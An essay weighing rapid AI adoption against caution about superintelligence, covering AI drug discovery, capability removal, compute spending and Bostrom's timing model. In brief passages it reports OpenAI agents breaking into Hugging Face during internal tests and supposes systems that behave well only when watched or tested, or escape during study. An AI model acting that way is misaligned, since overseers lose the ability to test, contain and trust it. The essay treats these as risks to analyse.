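The drug furthest along is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars the lungs and kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose a protein to attack and another to design the molecule, according to its *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The protein, TNIK, had never been linked to fibrosis. DonanımHaber reports that early discovery took 18 months and that the company had to test only 78 molecules. Insilico got the molecule ready for human testing in less than two years, while developers usually need four or five.

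The evidence that the drug works is promising but limited. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. But the researchers divided the patients among a placebo and three dosing schedules, so each group had fewer than 20 people, and chance could explain much of the difference.

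On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The company calls it the first phase III trial of an innovative drug from generative AI. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China and treat them for 52 weeks. If all goes well, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial, which would be late 2029 at the earliest.

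Faster discovery can shorten drug development by no more than the time discovery takes, an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose that discovery used to take 4.5 years, or 36% of the total, and that trials and approval take 8 years, which is roughly what rentosertib will have needed since its first human volunteers in late 2021. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12.5 years to about 8.5, making the whole process about 1.5 times as fast, and even instant discovery would leave the 8 years of trials and approval.

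Amodei's forecast could still hold, because the law describes one drug and his forecast covers many discoveries made in parallel. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates each year, patients would still wait about eight years for the first one, but ten times as many drugs could then arrive each year. The trials would need far more volunteers, though. Ten trials the size of rentosertib's would need 3,200 people with the same uncommon disease.

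AI could also help by finding drugs that work better. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect their effects. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. However, COVID-19 was spreading so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. Fibrosis progresses slowly, so researchers would have to wait longer to see whether a drug for it works. Even a far more capable AI could not show within a month that a drug is safe to take for ten years.

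A third possibility is a higher success rate. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. If better AI raised that to two in ten, patients would get twice as many new drugs without any trial becoming shorter. It would take results from many drugs to tell whether this is happening.

Rentosertib supports part of each case. Its discovery shows that specialised AI can already save years in the early stages of drug development, as Yudkowsky would expect. Insilico also earned about $106 million in the first half of 2026, mostly through deals with drug companies, so developers of specialised AI can make money without building a frontier model. But specialised tools have not removed the wait for trials, and supporters of general agents can argue that broader abilities would help there. Superhuman AI would probably bring few extra cures in the next few years, because most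 drugs that will reach patients before 2030 are already in trials. Over 10 or 20 years, the loss from not having it could be very large if Amodei is right, or modest if trials remain the bottleneck.

### Separating useful abilities from dangerous ones

A middle course would be to build more capable general-purpose models but remove abilities people could use to do serious harm. This would work only if developers can remove dangerous abilities without losing useful ones.

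In biology, the best experiment so far found little effect of either kind. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without help from large language models. Both groups could use the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

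The trial makes it less likely that mid-2025 models gave beginners much practical help. It can't rule out moderate help, and it doesn't cover experts or the much stronger models of late 2026. The result is also discouraging for people who want AI to speed up biology, because a model that can't help a novice with laboratory work is of limited use to new research assistants as well as to would-be attackers. Later models that do help novices will probably help both groups.

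The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training data before releasing it in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

Removing the material therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its gain over the earlier model. This is probably because hacking draws on general skill in programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The removal does not seem to have badly damaged the model's other abilities. In December, the model led the open-weight models on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight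 Models?*, 2026). But Moonshot has published the weights, so other people can train the model further and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

Removing data should work better when harm depends on a few specific facts than when it depends on broad skill. Moonshot's result is one company's score on one test, but it suggests that a developer can make a strong programming model somewhat worse at hacking, though not bad at it.

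People can also separate good uses of AI from bad ones with controls outside the model. Zuckerberg would rather control the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials than restrict scientific knowledge, and would speed up the approval of new treatments. He argues that wide access to cybersecurity skills helps defenders repair the many small systems that nobody else protects. In surveys in June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the release of Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss attacks on companies like the one on Hugging Face.

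### From revenue to stronger models

When a business buys access to a general-purpose model, the developer can spend part of the money on chips to train a better one. This link has become close at Anthropic. Its revenue exceeded $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

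In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic expected revenue of only about $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Its computing cost about $6.8 billion that year, so investors had to cover much of the bill. Anthropic's revenue now covers its computing costs, although it has other costs too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown.

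Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that the largest developers plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. They therefore still need investors, who are more willing to fund these projects if sales are growing, so adoption probably brings in more money than the sales alone.

Developers use some of their computing for research and training, which go into better models, and some to serve users. The table shows the split. The estimates for OpenAI are shares of computing use and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates for the other developers are shares of spending and come from Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*.

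| Developer | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| MiniMax (China), around 2025 | $0.14 billion (78%) | $0.04 billion (22%) |
| Z.ai (China), around 2025 | $0.18 billion (95%) | $0.01 billion (5%) |

In the short run, adoption can also slow research, because chips can't be used to train models while they are serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer short of chips has to turn customers away or give its researchers fewer chips. But paying customers also give the developer the money and the reason to order more chips, so over a few years adoption probably speeds up research.

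How much a customer contributes to frontier developers depends on what it buys. The mammography software in the Swedish trial is a separate product, and clinics that buy it don't have to pay a frontier developer. AI Consult does run on an OpenAI model, but the model cost only about 4 cents per patient. At that price, a billion clinic visits a year would bring in $40 million, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's current annual spending on computing. Businesses that run agents all day to write software pay far more. Supporters of caution therefore have little reason to worry that clinics are funding superintelligence, but more reason to worry about the general adoption of AI agents at work.

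### Meta's pledge and the 75% rule

If adoption pays for stronger models, companies could promise to use most of their computing power to serve users. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's claim that Meta had already committed the "significant majority" of its computing to products that serve people's immediate needs, though he gave no percentage.

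He also did not promise to stay out of the race. In his August essay, he wrote that any company that doesn't put substantial computing into self-improving AI will fall behind. He therefore wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still giving most of it to users. The technology newsletter Sources interprets this as a plan to build more capacity than the race requires, rather than to stop the race.

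Thayer proposes a specific share, 75% of computing for users. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing to run their systems for users, but does not name its source. Anthropic's share in 2025 was close to that estimate, while OpenAI's was higher. Thayer describes the rest as part of a race toward AI that builds its own successors without human involvement. This is an overstatement, because research and training also include ordinary model development and safety work.

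A 75% rule would slow research only briefly. OpenAI would have to cut research from about half of its computing to a quarter. But its total computing power quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate it would double in six months, giving researchers as much as they had before. Anthropic would have to cut research from 60% to 25%. If its computing grew fourfold a year, as its spending has, it would make up the loss in less than eight months. After that, computing for research would grow as fast as each company's total computing. A limit on the total amount of computing for research would slow it for longer than a limit on its share.

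Zuckerberg's own example suggests a worse problem, that users could keep a fixed share of computing and still direct only a small part of the intelligence. He writes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If a company gave such a system 25% of its computing and none of the improvement reached the rest, the system would have about 33 times as much effective computing as all the company's users together. The company could restore the balance by sharing the improvement with users, but only if it chose to. Zuckerberg mentions that several companies might reach this stage at about the same time and check one another, but he doubts that anyone can rely on superintelligence that people don't direct. His answer is that people must direct the large majority of intelligence toward their own goals.

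Checking the share would also be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had computing power equivalent to between 606,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes the wide range partly to the fact that outsiders can't fully separate frontier AI from Meta's other uses of AI, such as recommending advertisements. Embedded evaluators could see more, but they would still need a definition of "use". When a company's researcher asks an agent to write code for the next model, the agent runs a finished model, just as it does for a customer. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. If the rule counted such work as "use", a company could meet the 75% target while automating its own research.

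Outsiders can hold Meta to its pledge, and more computing for users could make useful AI cheaper. But the pledge is weak evidence of caution until Meta publishes a percentage, a definition and an outside check.

### Finding faults through wide use

Adoption may also make frontier AI safer, because people who use a system find faults its developer missed. A developer that tests a model on a million tasks could easily miss a fault that appears once in a million. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, they would run into that fault about 100 times.

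Zuckerberg goes further, arguing that people won't trust agents with important tasks unless the agents serve their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. He also thinks it is most dangerous for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since nobody else could then check what the models do. This second argument is better, because if a company releases each model soon after training it, the public and regulators can see roughly what AI can do before a much stronger system arrives.

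But a large number of users doesn't show that a product serves their interests, because people often use products that may be bad for them. Billions have used Facebook and Instagram, and Thomas reports that Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed the platforms to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

Wide use tends to reveal faults that are common, easy to notice and fixable. It exposed Waymo's trouble with construction zones before anyone was hurt. But hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model without noticing how many cases it missed. To find faults like that, someone has to collect the results and compare them with those of a good alternative.

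Customers also can't find faults that appear only in situations they never create. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and an AI system that helps design its successor will do that work inside the company developing it. A system that can tell when people are watching might behave well with every customer but differently during internal work. Learning from deployment is therefore a good reason to release systems in stages, with monitoring, but it doesn't justify expecting ordinary use to reveal the dangers of superintelligence in time.

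### How strong the links are

The evidence supports some of these links much better than others.

| Link | Assessment | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing medical tools need superhuman AI | No link: they already work without it | Nothing further |
| Finding cures much faster needs superhuman AI | Plausible but unmeasured | Success rates and trial times for drugs from specialised AI, compared with drugs from general agents |
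| A useful ability brings a dangerous one with it | Fairly strong for hacking, uncertain for biology | More training-data removals with scores for both abilities, and laboratory trials with current models |
| Revenue from general-purpose models pays for stronger ones | Strong | Published figures on how each company divides its computing |
| Revenue from medical tools pays for stronger models | Weak at current prices | Sales figures by industry |
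| Wide use exposes faults early | Strong for common, visible faults; weak for faults that appear only inside AI companies | Incident reports that separate customers' use from internal use |

A country could adopt most of today's medical AI quickly without doing much to speed up superintelligence. Rapid adoption of general-purpose agents across the economy is harder to combine with caution, because the revenue directly funds the development of the most advanced systems. Doing both would require a limit on how developers may spend that revenue, and a promise to serve users first would not be enough.

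## Weighing lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe

A limit that slowed the most advanced systems would also delay any cures that only those systems can find. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much delay is worth accepting. He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves out the impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future, although he defended its implications at length in earlier work.

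Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and that risk adds up. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses surgery is still in danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

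### The highest acceptable risk

The simplest version of the model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, *L*₁ the number they would have after a successful launch, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀

Dividing both sides by *L*₁ and rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk:

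*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. For *L*₁, he assumes that superintelligence would develop treatments that keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

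The 97% figure is only the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, under assumptions that leave out a great deal. Bostrom has since explained that he doesn't mean a risk that high is acceptable.

The argument doesn't depend on people living for 1,400 years, which nobody knows to be possible. A smaller gain in lifespan lowers the highest acceptable risk, but the formula permits large risks even for small gains. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. To justify a 10% chance of killing everyone, superintelligence would only have to raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 44.4. Anyone who thinks four extra years don't justify a 10% risk of extinction must think that something besides expected lifespan matters.

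### Waiting for safer systems

People could also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. Bostrom first assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting then lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die before the launch.

In the model, people have 40 years left on average, and one in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has only about an even chance of success, a loss of roughly 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each later year removes less risk, and after 9.4 years the loss from waiting another year would equal the gain.

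In general, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and *r* measures the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the launch point is a risk of about 19%. Someone who starts at 20% therefore waits only eight months.

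Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers remove 90% of the risk each year, even a 50% risk becomes small in less than two years. If they remove only 1% of a 50% risk each year, waiting helps so little that the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. Long waits make sense when the risk starts very high and progress is slow but not negligible. With an 80% risk that falls by 1% a year, for example, the best wait is 14 years.

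The model overstates the harm of waiting because it uses the same death rate for everyone in every year. At 2.5% a year, about 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is below 8%. Forty years is a fair average for remaining life, but most deaths come later than they do in the model. With the actual death rate, about 0.75% a year, the wait from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to roughly ten years.

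### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns

Bostrom then makes the value of a long life more realistic, adding one assumption at a time.

Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Discounting future years by 3% a year shrinks the 40 years to the equivalent of about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so the highest acceptable risk in the launch-now-or-never model drops from 97% to 44%, and waits become longer. Much of the original result therefore came from giving full weight to years centuries away.

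Better quality of life has the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the discounted prize doubles to about 65 years, and people should launch sooner. But with 3% discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, they should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good that life would be, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it. The quality gain can also make discounting shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

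Diminishing returns on extra years of life favour caution again. Ten more years mean more to someone who expects 30 than to someone who expects 1,390, and few people would flip a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Someone with these preferences would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet.

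The table adds these assumptions cumulatively. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the thresholds below the first row follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
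| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Plus diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The dates in the last column vary most. When safety progress is slow, modest changes in what people value move the best date from today to 29 years away and back. Nobody knows how fast safety is improving, so the model doesn't give a single best date.

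A wait also ends before the system is safe by ordinary standards. In the last row, people launch with a 21% chance of extinction if the risk falls from 50% by a tenth each year, and with a 48% chance if it falls by only 1% a year.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety to improve unevenly. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have one, they can examine how it works, run it in confined environments and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He assumes this would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and by 25% over the following year. Progress would then slow to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

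On these assumptions, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months after the system is completed, so that is the most valuable time to pause. If the system is five years away and researchers reduce the risk by 10% a year until then, the best pause before wide release is 3.6 months for a risk today of 20%, 1.3 years for 50%, and 3 years for 80%. If people could also choose how quickly to complete the system, they would often do best to finish it sooner so that this period of faster risk reduction starts earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

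The pauses are only as reliable as the assumed schedule. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumed progress would slow down at those points. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 supports the general idea that later pauses are more useful, but it doesn't show that a finished superintelligence would become much safer within months.

Building and testing a superhuman system may also be dangerous. In Bostrom's model, nothing goes wrong until launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. A far more capable system could escape while researchers were studying it, or its developer could use it to build a successor before releasing anything. Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment of launch and expects his reasoning to apply to a gradual process too. But if much of the danger comes from building and testing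 the system, reaching that stage quickly also brings the danger forward.

He also considers a policy that depends on test results instead of a fixed date. In this version, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. When the system is five years away and researchers cut the risk by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, good results let people launch earlier. The benefit would be smaller if systems behaved well only when they recognised a test, and it would disappear if developers ignored bad results.

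A real pause could also go wrong in ways that the formulas leave out. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, including these:

- A pause comes too early, nothing happens, and people become unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Badly designed rules slow useful applications without reducing the serious risks.
- Development moves to military programs or to less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends.
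- A temporary ban becomes permanent.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on this list, so it doesn't show that a pause would probably do more harm than good, but it does give him a reason to prefer some pauses to others. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. If American companies are six or seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as ChinaTalk estimated, together they could take the 3.6-month pause without losing their lead, but not the 1.3-year one. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

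### How better medicine changes the case for haste

Adopting beneficial medical AI quickly can strengthen the case for caution about superintelligence, because fewer people would then die during a delay. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as would die now during a wait of less than ten years. The case for waiting grows stronger even before the improvement arrives, because people who can see it coming already have longer to live and can be more patient.

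He also calculates the best pause if the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as superintelligence becomes possible. In the scenario where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.1. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, some pauses exceed 30 years.

Present tools are far from achieving this. Nobody has shown that AI-supported mammography or AI Consult lowers mortality at all. Even a cure for every cancer would change the result only moderately. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. In the simple timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, lowering the death rate by a fifth lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.2 years. That overstates the effect of curing cancer, since many of the people cured would soon die of something else. Halving the death rate would lengthen the wait to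 15.3 years, but would probably require treatments for ageing itself.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely life-extending treatments are without superintelligence. He models several rates of safety progress in detail, but his main results assume that mortality stays constant until launch. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts that possibility as another reason to pause as late as possible. He is also open to brain preservation, one of Yudkowsky's alternatives, but notes that hardly anyone signs up for it.

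The critic is right that the omission biases the results toward haste, but the size of the bias is unknown. Mortality could also rise. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality around the arrival of superintelligence would more likely be for the worse, because new treatments need years of trials while new weapons could spread quickly. If the death rate doubled, the best pause in the five-year scenario with an initial risk of 80% would shrink from 3 years to 1.3.

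### Who gains, who loses and who decides

According to a footnote in the paper, *p* can stand for the expected share of people who die as well as the chance that everyone does. If a gamble with a 96% chance of killing everyone raises life expectancy, then so does a plan that is certain to kill 96% of people and gives the other 4% another 1,400 years. Most people would call that plan mass murder, and the gamble is arguably worse because it will probably leave no survivors.

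Bostrom answers that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He adds that the lottery would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people count as an additional wrong. The distinction between killing and allowing is common in ethics, but it does little to excuse a developer who knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone, because that developer is doing more than letting progress continue.

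Averages also don't show how the benefits are shared. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400-year life and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would rise to 53.6 years, which would justify a 25% risk of extinction in the simple model. The other 99 people would face that risk without living any longer.

Even with equal access, people of different ages have different interests. In the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's undiscounted formula implies that someone with eight years left would want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

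One reply is that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, so the young deserve priority. Bostrom thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which successful superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds said that if they had a year left to live, they would give up at most one month of it for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

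In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He considers requiring unanimous consent too strict, because it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would find the trade absurd, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to push ahead anyway because the calculation favours it.

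On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a similar complaint about the surgery analogy by writing that the patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who the patient is. A heart patient can refuse to risk their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion people. The Future of Life Institute's survey of Americans suggests that many of them would refuse. People who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either, but a vote would at least include them.

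### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

People also want their children to live well and humanity to continue. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may accept an earlier one for their parents' sake. The wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out. In his replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that this wish belongs in a separate analysis, which he has put off.

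A reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Those people would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the chance of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Every wait in Bostrom's undiscounted results grew by at least four years.

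This objection is more damaging than doubt about 1,400-year lives because it holds even if all of Bostrom's factual assumptions are true. Near the best date, waiting a few years more or less makes little difference to life expectancy, so even mild concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, which is true, but the rerun's result doesn't depend on people valuing both equally.

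Other readers worry about outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the model, the worst outcome counts as zero further years of life. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years promised by success are good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom can disown a reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does write that the analysis implies no particular policy, and on LessWrong he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. The paper is useful as an exploration of that one view, but its abstract presents the surgery analogy without that qualification, so readers could easily mistake a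 conditional result for general advice.

### Counting future people

The impersonal view leads to a very different answer. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating how many people could live if humanity spread beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, there would be room for 10²³ people at a time. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second it delayed settling these stars.

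Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts future people should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this argument for speed looks overwhelming. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the value the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it.

The two views differ on how much delay a small gain in safety is worth. Suppose a delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

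- If only the world's 8.2 billion living people count, the gain is equivalent to saving 82 million of them. At 170,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 16 months, so a longer delay costs more than it saves.
- If future people count and humanity could flourish for a billion years, the gain is worth 1% of a billion years. A delay of up to ten million years would be justified.

The impersonal result depends on treating distant lives as equal to present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the ten million years would shrink to about four months. Many utilitarians reject such discounting because they think suffering matters as much in a thousand years as today. Other people think no one is wronged by never being born, so they see no loss in the empty galaxies. They can still object to extinction because of what it does to people who are alive.

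Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, since living people can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives in time. The 2026 paper works out that balance and doesn't retract the earlier argument. But the two papers support different parts of the case for combining fast adoption with caution. The impersonal view strongly supports caution about superintelligence, but it gives a clinic's patients almost no weight compared with 10²³ future people. The person-affecting view gives those patients full weight but justifies much larger risks of extinction. Someone who wants both fast adoption and great caution probably needs a mixed view, in which living people have a special claim and humanity's survival also matters for its own sake.

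The impersonal view doesn't support a permanent ban, however. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach most of that potential, giving it up forever could be such a catastrophe. A ban that lasted only until the technology was safe would sacrifice very little of that potential, even if it lasted for centuries, provided humanity survived its other dangers in the meantime.

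## Economic models of how fast to adopt and develop AI

Bostrom's life-expectancy model has one launch date for the whole world and no competing companies. Economists have built models in which some industries adopt AI before others, regulators learn about the danger over time, and companies race each other. The numbers in these models are mostly guesses, but the models help show which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

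### Adopting AI in some sectors before others

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) comes closest to a formal version of the two-part position. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some can't switch back.

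Adoption should start slowly for three reasons:

1. The new technology is no better than the old one at first, so a sector gains little by switching early.
2. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance has fallen to about 8%.
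3. A sector that waits keeps the option of never switching, whereas a sector that switches may get stuck.

A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds its expected loss. Let *R* be the sector's output with AI, where its output with the old technology is 1, and let *d* be the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of *R*. The condition is

*R* − 1 > *s* × [1/(*ρ* − *g*₀) + (*d* − 1) × *R*/(*ρ* − *g*₁)]

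where *s* is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output that a stuck sector can't return to, and the second is the damage beyond what AI still produces. Dividing by *ρ* − *g* turns a growing yearly amount into a single present value.

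Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% for the old technology and 2.6% for the new one, and a 50% chance of getting stuck in a disaster. The initial value of *s* is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A sector where damage would equal output should switch immediately only if AI raises its productivity by more than 25%. The threshold rises to about 94% where damage would be twice output. Where damage would be five times output, no productivity gain would justify switching immediately.

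Reversibility matters just as much. If the chance of getting stuck were 5% instead of 50%, the least harmful sector would need an advantage of only 2.5%. This supports adopting mammography software quickly, since a clinic can go back to having two radiologists read every scan as long as it still has enough skilled radiologists.

With these inputs, all sectors adopt the technology in about 40 years. The formula implies that the least harmful sectors switch after about 18 years and the most harmful after about 43. Much of the delay comes from assuming that AI starts with no advantage. That assumption is wrong for a tool that already nearly halves radiologists' reading workload, so the 40-year figure is not a forecast for medicine.

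Faster progress in AI can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Sectors where AI would do the least harm switch sooner, after about 9 years, but those where it would do the most harm wait longer because the damage would grow along with the technology. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the present value of that damage rises from about 71 times its yearly amount to 500 times. Sectors where AI would do less damage than the value of what it produces should instead adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

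Companies left to themselves adopt AI too early because they count only their own losses. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from AI disinformation while democracy suffers. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption everywhere without changing the order. Taxing each sector separately could change the order, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector.

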